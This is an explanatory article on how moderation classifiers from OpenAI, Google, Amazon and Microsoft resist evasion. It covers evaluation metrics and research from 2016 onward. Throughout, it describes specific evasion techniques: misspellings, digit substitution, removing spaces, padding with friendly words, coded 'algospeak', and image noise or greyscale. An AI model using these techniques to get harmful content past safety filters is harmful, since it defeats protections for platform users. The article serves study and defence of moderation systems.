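# How well content moderation classifiers resist evasion, by type of harm and by text or image

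## How moderation classifiers decide and how evasion is measured

Content moderation means deciding which posts, messages, pictures and videos an online service shows, restricts or removes. *Old Tricks, New Models* (Alecci, Marchiori and colleagues, 2026) describes purely manual review as costly, slow and hard to apply consistently, and notes that it exposes reviewers to harmful material. Services therefore use moderation classifiers, which are models that score a text or an image for harmful content so that the service can block it, let it pass or send it to a human reviewer. Each classifier works from a list of harm categories, which usually includes sexual content and violence and often hate and self-harm. Developers make many newer classifiers by adapting a foundation model, a large model trained on broad data, to moderation. OpenAI, for example, built its current moderation model on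 GPT-4o.

Some users try to get around these filters by misspelling a word, recolouring a picture or putting text inside an image, so that people still understand the content but the classifier no longer flags it. How often this works varies with the type of harm and the type of input. The published figures are hard to compare, partly because services cover different harms and researchers count success in different ways.

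### From a post to a decision

When a user uploads a picture, the service passes it to the classifier, which returns a score for each harm category. OpenAI's *Moderation*, a guide for developers, shows the result for a single frame of a war film. Scores run from 0 to 1, with higher scores meaning more confidence. The frame scores 0.86 for violence, 0.38 for graphic violence and about 0.001 for self-harm. The classifier flags it for violence but not for graphic violence. A flag in any one category is enough to flag the whole image, according to *Moderations*, OpenAI's reference page for the same service.

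A service flags content as harmful when its score is above a threshold. It can also set two thresholds, for example by blocking everything above 0.9, passing everything below 0.5 and sending the rest to a human moderator. An edit that lowers a picture's score from 0.95 to 0.6 would then get it past the automatic block but still send it to a moderator, while an edit that lowers the score to 0.3 would get it past both. Tests that record only "safe" or "unsafe" don't distinguish these outcomes, so their results describe the classifier and only indirectly the service around it. OpenAI advises customers to treat scores as signals for their own policy and not as an automatic decision to block. The possible uses it lists are filtering, human review and action against accounts that submit flagged content.

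Scores from different companies measure different things. Google's text service returns a confidence between 0 and 1, and Google Cloud's *Moderate text* warns that confidence is not severity. In its example, a sentence about a robot punching the speaker might score higher than one about a robot slashing the speaker, although many readers would call the slashing worse. Microsoft's Azure AI Content Safety rates severity, from 0 to 7 for text and as 0, 2, 4 or 6 for images. Google's image service reports likelihood in steps from "very unlikely" to "very likely". Amazon's image service, Rekognition, returns named labels with a confidence percentage and has a default threshold of 50%, which customers can change.

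Comparing services requires converting their outputs into yes or no. Alecci and colleagues, who audited the image services of OpenAI, Amazon and Google, used OpenAI's own flag. They counted an image as unsafe for Amazon if Rekognition returned any moderation label, and for Google if any category they considered was rated "likely" or "very likely". These rules are reasonable, but they affect the results. Rekognition also has labels for swimwear, alcohol and gambling, so a pornographic image that loses its "explicit" label after an edit but keeps a "swimwear" label would still count as caught. For Google, an image that drops from "likely" to "possible" counts as a miss, although a cautious customer might well send it to a moderator.

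The models also change. OpenAI says it plans to keep upgrading the model behind its service and that customers who set their own thresholds may have to recalibrate them. A measured evasion rate therefore applies only to the model as it was when tested, even if the product name stays the same.

### Which harms each service covers

The four large commercial providers document different coverage for text and images. The table reflects their documentation as it stood between November 2025 and September 2026, except for Amazon's image labels, which come from its guide to the 2024 model change.

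| Service | Hate | Sexual content | Violence | Self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI omni-moderation | Text only | Text and images; content involving minors in text only | Text and images | Text and images |
| Azure AI Content Safety | Text and images | Text and images | Text and images | Text and images |
| Google text moderation and SafeSearch | Text only | Text and images | Text and images | Text only, inside a broader category |
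| Amazon Comprehend (text) and Rekognition (images) | Text; in images, hate symbols | Text and images | Text and images | Images only |

OpenAI's model accepts images for only six of its 13 categories. Harassment, hate, advice on illicit acts and sexual content involving minors are text-only. If a customer sends an image without text, OpenAI returns a score of 0 for each of these. The 0 means the model did not assess the image for that category, but it is easy to misread as a finding that the image contains no hate, for example.

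Microsoft has the most even coverage of the four. It covers hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm in text, in images and in images combined with text.

Google has separate products for moderating images and text. Google Cloud's *Detect explicit content (SafeSearch)* lists five image categories: adult, spoof, medical, violence and racy. It has no category for hate or self-harm. The text product has 16 attributes, one of which, "Death, Harm & Tragedy", groups self-harm with accidents and disasters. A moderator can't tell from a high score on that attribute alone whether the text came from a person in crisis or a news report about an earthquake.

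Amazon has the reverse gap, with a self-harm label for images but none for text. AWS's *Trust and safety* lists seven categories of toxic English text, including hate speech, sexual speech and threats, and AWS's *ToxicContent*, a technical reference page from 2026, lists the same seven. AWS's *Testing Content Moderation version 7 and transforming the API response* places the self-harm image label on the third level of a hierarchy, under "Violence" and then "Graphic Violence". Some customers read only the top level, so they see self-harm images labeled as violence and may apply a rule for violent posts where an offer of help would be more suitable. The labels in Rekognition's "Hate Symbols" category are for Nazi, white supremacist and extremist symbols, not for hate speech printed over an ordinary photograph.

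Evasion can be measured only for harms that a service has a category for. Without one, an image of the harm may pass both before and after it is edited, and a careless count could include this as either a successful evasion or a stable decision. Alecci and colleagues therefore kept only three of the 11 categories in UnsafeBench, one of the image collections they used. These were sexual content, violence and self-harm, the ones that OpenAI's model can detect in images.

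Their results on a second collection, Hateful Memes, are harder to interpret. They sent each of its 11,605 memes to OpenAI's model as a single image, without a transcript of its text, and the model flagged 1,337. According to OpenAI's documentation, images sent alone get a hate score of 0, so those flags presumably came from another category, such as violence or sexual content. If so, they tested whether those other flags survived the edits, and we can learn little from the result about how well the model detects hate.

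### What counts as evasion

An edit counts as evasion only if the classifier passes the edited item and people still understand the harmful content. Testers can easily check the first condition by submitting the item to the classifier. The second is harder to check, but the test is meaningless without it, because anyone can get an image past a filter by blurring it until nothing is recognisable. When Alecci and colleagues increased random noise step by step with no limit on the damage, every pornographic image that OpenAI's model had flagged passed at some noise level, though some of those images may have been close to unrecognisable by then.

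The direct way to check how people perceive edited items is to show them the items and ask what they see. This is slow and exposes participants to the material. Many tests use a calculation instead. Alecci and colleagues used the Multi-Scale Structural Similarity Index Measure (MS-SSIM), which compares the structure of two images at several resolutions and gives 1 if they are identical. They set a minimum similarity. For each image and each adjustable edit, such as blur or noise, they kept the strongest tested version that met that minimum and recorded whether the classifier still flagged it.

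Similarity to the original only approximates whether people can still understand an edited image, and it can err in both directions. Inverting a photograph's colours changes nearly every pixel, yet most people can still tell what it shows. A small smudge over one word of a meme hardly changes the similarity but may remove the meaning. For colour inversion and other edits of fixed strength, Alecci and colleagues set no minimum similarity and treated the results as recognisable.

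An edited item may also be less harmful than the original, and a similarity score can't show whether it is. Microsoft reserves its highest image ratings for explicit detail, so if heavy blurring hides that detail, a lower rating may be correct under the policy.

### What the tester can see and change

Test results also depend on how much access the tester has to the model. In a white-box test, the tester has the model itself and can compute its gradients. For an image, the gradient shows how much the score would rise or fall if each pixel changed slightly. A program can use it to compute a small change to the whole picture that lowers the score as much as possible. In a black-box test, the tester sees only the outputs, as is usual with a commercial service, whose model stays on the company's servers.

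A black-box tester can apply the white-box method to a substitute model and hope that the resulting changes also work on the real target. Earlier research that Alecci and colleagues cite found that such changes transfer less well when the two models differ in training data, architecture or class balance. Their own audit used seven ready-made edits, including blur, noise and conversion to greyscale, which require neither a substitute model nor knowledge of the target.

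But "black-box" access varies in how much it reveals. A developer using OpenAI's service sees a score with many decimal places and can tell whether an edit lowered it slightly. A SafeSearch customer sees only a likelihood category. An ordinary user of a social network sees only whether the post stays up, possibly after a moderator has looked at it. An evasion rate measured through a developer's account doesn't apply directly to ordinary users, who have less information and more layers of moderation to get past.

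Evasion tests also differ in whether the tester adapts to the system's responses. In a fixed test, the tester chooses the edits beforehand and applies the same ones to every item. This is easy to repeat, so a developer can rerun the test after each model update and compare the numbers. In an adaptive test, the tester uses each response to change the next attempt, which is closer to how a determined user behaves. A classifier that does well on a fixed test resists the edits on the list, but it may not resist someone who keeps trying.

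Even without adaptation, the evasion rate depends on the number of attempts allowed. If two edits each get 10 of 100 flagged images past the classifier, a person who may try both will get 10 to 20 images through, depending on how much the two groups overlap. From the same data, a study that reports each edit separately will publish two rates of 10%, while one that counts an image as evading the classifier when any edit works will publish a rate of up to 20%.

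### The metrics and a worked example

Take 100 harmful images, of which a classifier flags 60. Recall is the share of harmful items that the classifier flags:

recall = flagged harmful items / all harmful items = 60 / 100 = 60%

Precision is the share of flagged items that really are harmful, so it needs some harmless images as well. Add 1,000 of them and suppose that the classifier wrongly flags 20:

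precision = flagged harmful items / all flagged items = 60 / 80 = 75%

Those 20 mistakes are over-blocking, the flagging of harmless content. OpenAI notes that a classifier can flag even a chatbot's refusal if the refusal discusses the harmful subject. Precision also depends heavily on how rare harmful content is. If the same classifier checked 10,000 harmless images at the same 2% error rate, it would wrongly flag 200 of them, and precision would drop to 23%. A test set in which half the items are harmful will therefore make precision look much better than it would be on a service where such items are rare.

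Lowering the threshold lets the classifier catch more harmful items but usually produces more false flags. AWS describes its default of 50 as a balance between the two and leaves the choice to the customer.

Now someone edits all 100 harmful images, and 15 of the 60 that the classifier had flagged pass. Alecci and colleagues define the attack success rate (ASR) of an edit as follows:

ASR = items flagged before the edit that pass after it / items flagged before the edit = 15 / 60 = 25%

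Recall, meanwhile, has fallen from 60% to 45%. The 40 images that the classifier missed from the start never enter the ASR. Someone who reads only "25%" might suppose that the classifier still catches three quarters of the harmful images, when it catches fewer than half. As long as the 40 missed images go on passing, the two measures have a simple relation:

recall after the edit = recall before the edit × (1 − ASR) = 60% × 0.75 = 45%

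An edit can also make the classifier flag images it had missed. If this happened with 5 of the 40 missed images, recall after the edit would be 50%, and the ASR would remain 25%.

This matters most when someone ranks classifiers. Suppose a second classifier flags 90 of the same 100 images, then misses 27 of those 90 after the edit. Its ASR is 30%, worse than the first classifier's 25%, but most services would prefer it because it still catches 63 edited images, compared with 45 for the first.

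The same thing happens in real data. Alecci and colleagues found that, of 1,000 unedited pornographic images, OpenAI's model let through 88, Amazon's 38 and Google's 15. None of these count towards the ASR. Converting the images to greyscale got 4.17% of those flagged by OpenAI's model past it, which is about 38 images, less than half the number it had let through unedited.

Leaving out the initial misses is reasonable, because the aim was to measure the stability of decisions separately from accuracy, and the labels in public datasets contain errors and don't always match a company's policy. But this means the formula doesn't account for whether a flagged image was harmful. If a classifier wrongly flags a harmless picture and an edit removes the flag, that counts as a successful attack, although nothing harmful got through. This should hardly matter in a dataset of pornography, but it could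 in one such as Hateful Memes, which contains both harmless and hateful memes.

Other studies divide by something else. The worked example gives three different rates, depending on the choice:

| What the study counts | Calculation | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Images that newly pass, out of those flagged before | 15 / 60 | 25% |
| Images that newly pass, out of all harmful images | 15 / 100 | 15% |
| All images that pass after the edit, out of all harmful images | 55 / 100 | 55% |

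Papers have used "attack success rate" for more than one of these measures, so a classifier with a 55% rate in one study may be as robust as one with a 25% rate in another.

Robust accuracy looks at the same events from the defender's side. It is the share of correctly classified items that the classifier still gets right after the edit:

robust accuracy = items classified correctly both before and after the edit / items classified correctly before it

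For the harmful images alone, robust accuracy is 45 / 60, or 75%, which is 1 minus the ASR. If the calculation also includes the 980 of 1,000 harmless images that the classifier correctly passed, and those decisions don't change, robust accuracy becomes 1,025 / 1,040, or 98.6%, even though the classifier has lost a quarter of its correct flags. Much of the research on adversarial attacks instead divides by all items, including those the model got wrong at the start, which gives 45% for the 100 harmful images.

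Calculating an ASR from few flagged items adds sampling error. With 60 flagged images, an ASR of 25% has a 95% margin of error of roughly 11 percentage points either way. A large dataset doesn't always prevent this, because the margin depends on the number of flagged items in each harm category. In the UnsafeBench part of their audit, Alecci and colleagues started with 3,010 images in three categories, and OpenAI's model flagged 704. Any comparison between self-harm and violence uses only some of those 704 images.

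All of these measures depend on where the threshold sits. AUC-ROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not. The curve plots recall against the share of harmless items that the classifier wrongly flags, for every possible threshold, and the area under it has a convenient meaning:

AUC-ROC = the chance that a random harmful item scores higher than a random harmless one (ties count as half)

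An AUC-ROC of 1 means that the classifier separates the two groups perfectly, and 0.5 is what guessing would achieve. In a test of evasion, AUC-ROC can suggest whether changing the threshold would restore recall. For example, suppose three harmful images score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.6, and two harmless ones score 0.4 and 0.2. With a threshold of 0.5, recall is 100%, and AUC-ROC is 1. An edit then lowers the harmful scores to 0.6, 0.45 and 0.35. Recall falls to a third, but AUC-ROC falls only to 0.83, because the harmful image still scores higher in five of the six possible pairs of one harmful and one harmless image. A threshold of 0.3 would catch all three harmful images again, but would also flag one harmless image. If AUC-ROC had dropped to 0.5, no threshold would have helped much.

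The harmless images in such a calculation should normally be unedited. People who post harmless pictures on a real service have no reason to disguise them, so the classifier has to separate edited harmful images from ordinary photographs whose scores have not changed. If a tester blurs both groups, all the scores may fall together and AUC-ROC may hardly change.

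## Misspellings and coded words against early text classifiers, 2016 to 2021

One of the earliest well-documented cases of evasion involved a list of banned words, not a classifier. By May 2012, Instagram, Pinterest and Tumblr had announced plans to limit content that promoted eating disorders, after press reports about blogs that carried it. The communities that post this content present anorexia and bulimia as reasonable ways of living, and members exchange advice and support. Instagram removed some of the communities' most common hashtags from its search results, although people could still post them. It left others searchable but added warnings and links to help.

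Stevie Chancellor, then a doctoral student at Georgia Tech, and her colleagues studied 2.5 million of these communities' posts from 2011 to 2014 to see how people reacted to the tag restrictions. According to Georgia Tech's summary of the study, *Banning Words on Instagram Doesn’t Help* (2016), people largely stopped using the banned tags and switched to nearly identical spellings. They created hundreds of variants of the 17 restricted tags, about 40 per tag on average and 107 for one. The variants drew 15 to 30% more likes and comments than the originals. Posts under them also mentioned self-harm, isolation and thoughts of suicide more often than posts from the wider community of people with eating disorders.

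Munmun De Choudhury, one of the researchers, attributed the higher engagement to how search worked. Before the ban, a search for a tag found only that tag, while afterwards it brought up dozens of similar, uncensored ones. The engagement figures are weak evidence for the university's conclusion that the ban had made things worse, because they compare old tags with new ones. The people who followed a tag through several spellings were probably the most committed members, who may have liked and commented more anyway. The data do clearly show that banning an exact spelling stops only that spelling. A follow-up study of more than two million Instagram posts, *#anorexia, #anarexia, #anarexyia* (Stewart, Chancellor and colleagues, 2017), found that unusual spellings became more frequent over time.

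### Nine phrases and Google's Perspective

A trained classifier should do better than a word list, because it learns from many examples how abusive text differs from ordinary text. In February 2017 Google and its sister company Jigsaw launched Perspective, a service that scores how "toxic" a comment is. Panels of ten people had rated the millions of comments used to train it. The developers defined a toxic comment as one so rude, disrespectful or unreasonable that it would probably make someone leave a discussion. The New York Times planned to have Perspective screen its readers' comments first and human moderators review whatever it flagged.

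That same month, *Deceiving Google's Perspective API Built for Detecting Toxic Comments* (Hosseini, Kannan and colleagues, 2017) reported an adaptive black-box test that altered the insulting words in nine abusive phrases from Perspective's own demonstration site. The changes, made by hand, were to repeat a letter, swap two letters, or put dots or spaces inside a word. The original phrases had toxicity scores between 79% and 91%, and the altered ones between 2% and 20%. A change that worked on a word in one phrase was likely to work in another, so an attacker could build a dictionary of altered words and reuse it.

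A test on nine hand-picked phrases can show that evasion is possible, but it can't measure how often it works. Random changes to the toxic words were less reliable, and Perspective gave most random or misspelled words a toxicity score of 34%. On the other hand, the researchers did not look for the most effective change to each phrase.

The researchers also tested for false alarms by adding "not" to the same nine phrases, so that a sentence calling someone an idiot now denied it. Perspective still gave these harmless versions toxicity scores between 65% and 84%. On average, the original insults scored 85%, the denials 76% and the misspelled insults 14%. Perspective seems to have reacted mainly to the insulting word and very little to the rest of the sentence, which would explain both its low scores for misspelled insults and its high scores for denials.

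### Why a changed letter matters so much

A larger test the following year helps to explain this. In *All You Need is "Love"*, Gröndahl, Pajola and colleagues (2018) rebuilt seven hate-speech classifiers from four earlier papers, five that worked with words and two that worked with characters. They used six automatic methods to alter the hateful texts in the classifiers' test sets.

A word-based model has a fixed vocabulary taken from its training data and replaces any other word with a single "unknown" symbol. A misspelled slur therefore gets the same symbol as a rare place name or a harmless typo. If someone removes all the spaces from a post, the post becomes one unknown word, and its classification depends on which class the model happens to associate with that symbol.

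A character-based model instead uses short fragments of text, in this case one to five characters long. The word "terrible" contains 30 such fragments. Swapping the "i" and the "b" leaves 15 intact, and the model can still use those, while a word-based model no longer recognizes the word at all.

Gröndahl and colleagues measured performance with the F1 score, which combines precision and recall:

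F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A classifier with 75% precision and 60% recall has an F1 of 0.67, and one that catches no hateful text has an F1 of 0. The table gives the range of F1 scores on hateful text for each group of models.

| Change to the hateful text | Character-based models | Word-based models | Word-based models retrained on altered text |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.75 | 0.43–0.76 | – |
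| Letters swapped inside words | 0.55–0.60 | 0.23–0.40 | 0.35–0.67 |
| Numbers in place of letters | 0.59–0.61 | 0.00–0.19 | 0.33–0.77 |
| Spaces added inside words | 0.75 | 0.04–0.43 | 0.34–0.66 |
| All spaces removed | 0.54–0.56 | 0.00–0.01 | 0.00–0.02 |
| Common English words added | 0.48–0.50 | 0.04–0.64 | 0.38–0.75 |
| Words typical of harmless posts added | 0.47–0.48 | 0.01–0.50 | 0.27–0.74 |

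Retraining helped most when the change was predictable. Replacing letters with numbers, for example, follows a fixed rule, so the model can learn the new forms. Retraining helped least when all the spaces were removed, because the model could then recognise a post only if its training data included that exact post.

Some of the gap between the character-based and word-based models may come from their training data. Both character-based models were trained on Wikipedia comments, and all five word-based models on tweets, which are much shorter. But the word-based models' near-zero scores after spaces were removed result directly from how they process text.

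Adding harmless words hurt both groups for a different reason, since the hateful words remain and are spelled correctly. Gröndahl and colleagues attribute this to classifiers judging by "prevalence" when they should judge by "presence". A classifier weighs everything in the text and chooses the class with more evidence, so enough friendly words can outweigh a slur. A human reader would still recognize a hateful message that ended with a compliment. One word-based model's score fell only from 0.50 to 0.45 at worst. Most of the non-hateful tweets in its training data were offensive, so polite words were only weak evidence that a text was not hateful.

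In a last experiment, the researchers removed all the spaces and added one friendly word. The F1 scores of the word-based models fell to 0.01 or less, and those of the character-based models fell to between 0.52 and 0.55. Perspective had changed by then, and the altered phrases from 2017, which had scored at most 0.20, now scored between 0.38 and 0.94. Removing the spaces and adding the friendly word still brought all nine phrases below 0.40, the level under which Perspective rated a comment "unlikely to be considered toxic".

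It is less certain that people could still read the altered texts, because Gröndahl and colleagues did not test this with human participants. They relied on their own judgement and on earlier psychological research, which found that the middle letters of a word matter less to readers than the first and last. They admit that text without spaces is noticeably harder to read.

Unknown words can also make a classifier look better than it is. One of the word-based models seemed unusually good at telling offensive tweets from hateful ones, and correctly passed 89% of the offensive but non-hateful ones. It did so largely because over 40% of the words in an average tweet from that set were outside its vocabulary, and it associated unknown words with harmless text.

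### Testing one ability at a time

Researchers usually tested a hate-speech model on a held-back portion of its own dataset, which had the same gaps and biases as the training data, so the overall score would not expose mistakes the model had learned from them. *Not Judging a User by Their Cover* (2020) gives an example from Perspective's training data, where most comments that mentioned a race, religion or gender were toxic. The individual labels were mostly right, but the model learned to treat the identity words themselves as signs of toxicity. This would have raised its score on test comments from the same source.

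*HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) uses a method from software engineering, in which testers check each function of a program separately. The researchers based its 29 tests on a review of earlier research and interviews with 21 employees of 16 British, German and American organisations that deal with online hate. Eighteen tests cover different expressions of hate, such as threats, slurs and five kinds of altered spelling. The other 11 contain harmless text that resembles hate, such as a post that quotes an abusive remark to condemn it. The researchers wrote short sentences for each test, often from templates into which they could insert the names of different groups. Five people then labelled every sentence. If fewer than four agreed with the intended label, the researchers dropped the sentence and others from the same template, which left 3,728 cases.

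In December 2020 Perspective classified 76.6% of the test sentences correctly, the best result among the four models in the study. Röttger and colleagues used its score for attacks on identity, with a threshold of 50%. But Perspective wrongly flagged 128 of the 133 sentences that reject hate, for example by stating that no Muslim deserves to die, which is an accuracy of only 3.8%. These sentences make up less than 4% of the collection, so fixing every one of these errors would have raised the overall score only to about 80%, and anyone comparing models by their overall scores could easily have missed the problem.

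Perspective caught 89.5% of the hateful cases overall. In the separate tests, it caught about 95% of those with normal spelling but only about 76% of those with altered spelling. Altered spellings made up 30% of the hateful cases and about two thirds of the ones it missed. Among the spelling tests, it did worst when numbers replaced letters, catching 68.2%.

Two versions of BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, did worse, with 48.0% and 43.9% on the same test. BERT splits an unfamiliar word into smaller known pieces, so it rarely needs a symbol for unknown words, but those pieces may carry little of a disguised slur's meaning.

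A good result on a single test can mislead too. SiftNinja, a commercial model from Two Hat, correctly allowed 96.2% of the sentences that reject hate, but it also allowed 91% of all the hateful cases, so it let nearly everything through. Results on harmless sentences therefore need to be read together with results on their hateful counterparts.

HateCheck also helps settle a disagreement about Perspective's progress. *Not Judging a User by Their Cover* describes great improvement between 2017 and 2020, while *Not-in-Perspective* (2026), which deals with negated insults, reports no significant improvement since Hosseini and colleagues' study. Both may be right, because Perspective had become better at reading altered spellings but was still poor at negation. After Perspective was updated again in 2022, *Critical Perspectives* (Piedras, Rosenblatt and Wilkins, 2023) still found other serious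 weaknesses across several kinds of toxic language.

Röttger and colleagues warn that a good result shows only that a model lacks one particular weakness. The test cases are a fixed set of short English sentences, averaging nine words. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) extended the method to ten languages and adapted the spelling tests to Arabic and Mandarin script. It is also a fixed test, so it can't show how well a model would resist a person determined to evade it.

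### Collecting data from people who try to fool the model

In *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety*, Dinan, Humeau and colleagues (2019) made deliberate evasion part of a classifier's training. They first trained a BERT model on Wikipedia comments, then asked crowdworkers, who do small online tasks for pay, to write offensive messages that the model would mark as safe. The task was a simple game in which workers saw the model's response and had two attempts to score each point. The researchers collected 1,000 successful messages, retrained the model on them and gave the new version to the workers, who now had to fool both it and the original. They did this for three rounds. For comparison, they also collected 3,000 offensive messages from workers who had no model to beat.

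The workers soon mostly stopped using obvious words. Profanity appeared in 18.2% of the ordinary messages but in only 2.6% of those from the first round and 1.2% of those from the third. The word "not" rose from 2.8% in the ordinary messages to 9.8% in the third round. The workers also used more figurative language and more remarks that are offensive only to someone who knows certain facts about the world.

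On test messages from the third round, the model trained on all three rounds reached an F1 of 59.9 out of 100, while the model trained on the ordinary messages reached 13.7. Both models had the same number of examples, so the way people collected them mattered a great deal. However, the F1 on the original Wikipedia comments fell from 83.3 to 78.0. The 59.9 also doesn't measure how well the final model would do against people trying to fool it in particular. The second-round model scored 0 on the third-round messages because the workers had written every one of them to get past it, and the final model would have scored 0 on a fourth round for the same reason.

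*Learning from the Worst* (Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues, 2020) used the same approach for hate speech on a larger scale, with 20 trained annotators, four rounds and 41,255 texts. From the second round on, half of the texts were minimal edits that made a hateful text harmless or the reverse, for instance by negating an attack or aiming it at the local council instead of an ethnic group. A model can't classify both texts in such a pair correctly by reacting to a single slur. In the third and fourth rounds, the annotators also took ideas from hate sites to keep the examples realistic.

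The model became harder to fool with each round, and accuracy on HateCheck rose from 60% for the first round to 95% for the fourth. However, HateCheck isn't a fully independent measure of this improvement. Vidgen and Zeerak Waseem worked on both projects, and both projects used earlier research to decide which weaknesses to target. The annotators were therefore producing training examples for some of the same weaknesses that HateCheck tests.

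In the second round, the model did well on new texts by annotators whose writing it had trained on, but much worse on texts by other annotators. Vidgen and colleagues therefore took about half of each test set from annotators who had contributed nothing to the training data. A service faces the same problem on a far larger scale, since most people who try to get past its classifier had no part in training it.

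### Algospeak

Around 2021, people began to use the word "algospeak" for coded expressions meant to avoid automated moderation, whether real or only suspected. Some are respellings like those used on Instagram a decade earlier. Others are ordinary words with a second meaning, such as "panini" for the pandemic or "leg booty" for the LGBTQ community. Spell-checkers and character-based models don't help with this second kind because the words are spelled correctly. A classifier's training data may include thousands of uses of "panini" in posts about lunch, and a service that blocked the word would mostly remove posts about sandwiches.

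Coded words also make evasion harder to define, because often only some people understand them. The actress Julia Fox left a seemingly unsympathetic comment under a TikTok post about "mascara" without knowing that the word stood for sexual abuse, and later apologised. An annotator who doesn't know the code will label such a post harmless, so a correct flag will count as a false alarm.

In a 2022 poll, nearly a third of American social media users said they had used emojis or alternative phrases to get around moderation, a practice known as algospeak. Some of them meant harm, and communities that promote anorexia use algospeak. But TikTok users also use it to discuss self-harm and support people who struggle with it, and survivors of sexual violence use it to describe what happened to them. They have reason to worry about automated moderation, which can penalise a supportive post because it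 contains the same words as a harmful one. In interviews, 19 TikTok creators described the platform's moderation as often inaccurate, seemingly random and biased against marginalised groups.

A classifier that learns to flag every coded word for self-harm would therefore also catch many of these supportive posts. To detect this, an evaluator needs a test set with both harmful and supportive coded posts, labelled by people who understand the code. In 2016, the Georgia Tech researchers suggested that instead of blocking the restricted hashtags, Instagram leave them searchable, show links to help organisations on the results page, and offer recovery-related terms in the search box rather than more variants.

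## The move to foundation models, from 2022

To recognise a coded word such as "panini", a classifier has to use the rest of the post as context. From 2022 on, developers hoped that foundation models would do this better than earlier classifiers. These models learn from a very large amount of general text, full of slang, typos and paraphrases, before developers give them any labelled examples of hate or self-harm. Someone who rewords a threat to evade such a model therefore needs wording that is unfamiliar from all of its training, while wording missing from the labelled posts was often enough to evade an older classifier.

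The model also interprets each word in context, which should help with negation, quotation and double meanings. Because it can learn a new category from fewer examples, a service can cover more kinds of harm. Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues (2025), in *CoPE*, describe large language models as more likely than earlier systems to understand nuance and handle new policies and harms.

Training on general text may not be enough to make a model resist evasion. Google had trained BERT this way, yet it did worse than Perspective on HateCheck's sentences with numbers in place of letters. The hope that newer models would do better therefore depended largely on their being far larger and trained on far more text.

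### OpenAI's method in 2022

*A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI built the model behind the moderation service it launched in 2022. OpenAI started from a small GPT model and gave it a separate output for each harm category. OpenAI has since replaced this model but still uses much of the method.

The researchers first wrote a taxonomy that defined five main categories of harm: sexual content, hate, violence, self-harm and harassment. They divided the first three by severity, so that a hateful threat, a derogatory stereotype and a quotation of hate speech in a news commentary fell into separate subcategories. This gave annotators fewer borderline cases to disagree about. They trained the model to score the five main categories and three severe subcategories: sexual content involving minors, hateful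 threats and graphic violence.

When instructions were vague, annotators relied on their own judgement, and their inconsistent labels made the model harder to train. The researchers held regular meetings about ambiguous cases and rewrote the instructions afterwards. They also stopped auditing randomly chosen labels, because an annotator who marks everything as harmless will almost always agree with an auditor. Instead, for each category, auditors checked ten texts that annotators had labelled harmful and ten that the model had scored above 50%.

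Some errors remained, so the researchers periodically split the training data in half, trained a model on each half and used it to score the other half. They then audited a sample of the texts where the model's prediction differed from the label. If more than 30% of the sample had wrong labels, annotators relabelled all the texts with such a mismatch.

The hardest problem was finding enough harmful text. Only 0.04% of the user prompts that OpenAI sampled involved self-harm, so annotators would have had to read about 2.5 million random prompts to find 1,000 examples. OpenAI instead used active learning, in which the current model helps choose what people label next. Annotators labeled some random texts, some with high scores in a harm category, and some with scores near 0.5, where the model was least certain.

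The researchers ran three rounds of this in an experiment. In each round, they scored 500,000 texts from OpenAI's service and chose about 2,000 for labelling. The table shows how much of the chosen text was harmful.

| Category | Random selection | Active learning |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 1.49% | 25.53% |
| Violence | 0.48% | 9.92% |
| Harassment | 0.55% | 6.41% |
| Hate | 0.17% | 3.09% |
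| Self-harm | 0.09% | 1.85% |

At these rates, a batch of 2,000 texts contains about 37 on self-harm, compared with two in a random batch. But apart from a random portion, the method selects texts that the model already rates as possibly harmful. A disguised post that scores near zero reaches the annotators only if it is picked at random, so the model is rarely trained on the posts it misjudges most.

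For self-harm and graphic violence, the researchers had hardly any public data, so they had GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI language model, write the first examples. Their templates varied the narrator, the type of text and the writing level. In one template, they told GPT-3 not to use the phrase "self-harm", presumably so that the classifier wouldn't depend on it.

They also generated 69,000 sentences from templates that applied the same negative descriptions to groups of people and to objects, such as a black blanket. Neither the group nor the insult was enough to make a sentence hateful, so the model had to consider both. To measure the effect, they used the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which can be read as follows:

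AUPRC = average precision over all levels of recall, from 0 to 1

A perfect classifier scores 1, while random guessing scores the share of items that are harmful, for example 0.05 if 5% are. This makes the measure stricter than AUC-ROC when harmful items are rare, but scores for common and rare categories aren't directly comparable as a result.

The template sentences raised AUPRC from 0.417 to 0.551 for hate, but only from 0.063 to 0.086 for self-harm. Labelled text from OpenAI's own service raised the scores much more, to 0.843 for hate and 0.621 for self-harm with 60,000 examples. Public datasets consisted largely of short posts from places like Twitter and Wikipedia, while the prompts people sent to OpenAI's models were usually much longer.

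There was a partial substitute for labelled production text. In domain adversarial training, one part of the network tries to tell public texts from production texts, and the rest learns to represent them in a way that makes this difficult:

training goal = minimise (classification error + 0.01 × the largest difference the network can find between the two sources)

The method needs production text, but that text doesn't have to be labelled. It raised the self-harm score from 0.063 to 0.281 when all the labelled data were public, but only from 0.621 to 0.632 when labelled production text was also available.

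OpenAI staff red-teamed each new model before release, trying to make it fail. In one round, they found that the model gave high hate scores to texts containing the "#" sign, probably because many hateful training examples were tweets. It also treated hatred of black cats much like hatred of black people. The researchers then generated examples to correct these faults and adjusted the mix of training data. They acknowledged that red-teaming by staff did not scale. Only about 5% of the training texts were in languages other than English.

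On OpenAI's public test set, OpenAI's finished model had an AUPRC of 0.797 for hate, against 0.691 for Google's Perspective. On data from Jigsaw, the Google unit that developed Perspective, Perspective was better at detecting toxic comments, with an AUPRC of 0.977 against 0.930. Each model did better on text labeled according to its own developer's definitions, so the results don't show which was the better classifier.

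### Omni-moderation

In September 2024 OpenAI introduced omni-moderation, a model based on GPT-4o that accepts both text and images. It added two text categories for advice on wrongdoing, with and without violence, according to OpenAI's announcement, *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* (2024). OpenAI's developer guide still offers it as the general model for text and images, alongside a separate image classifier for child sexual abuse material that only approved organisations can use.

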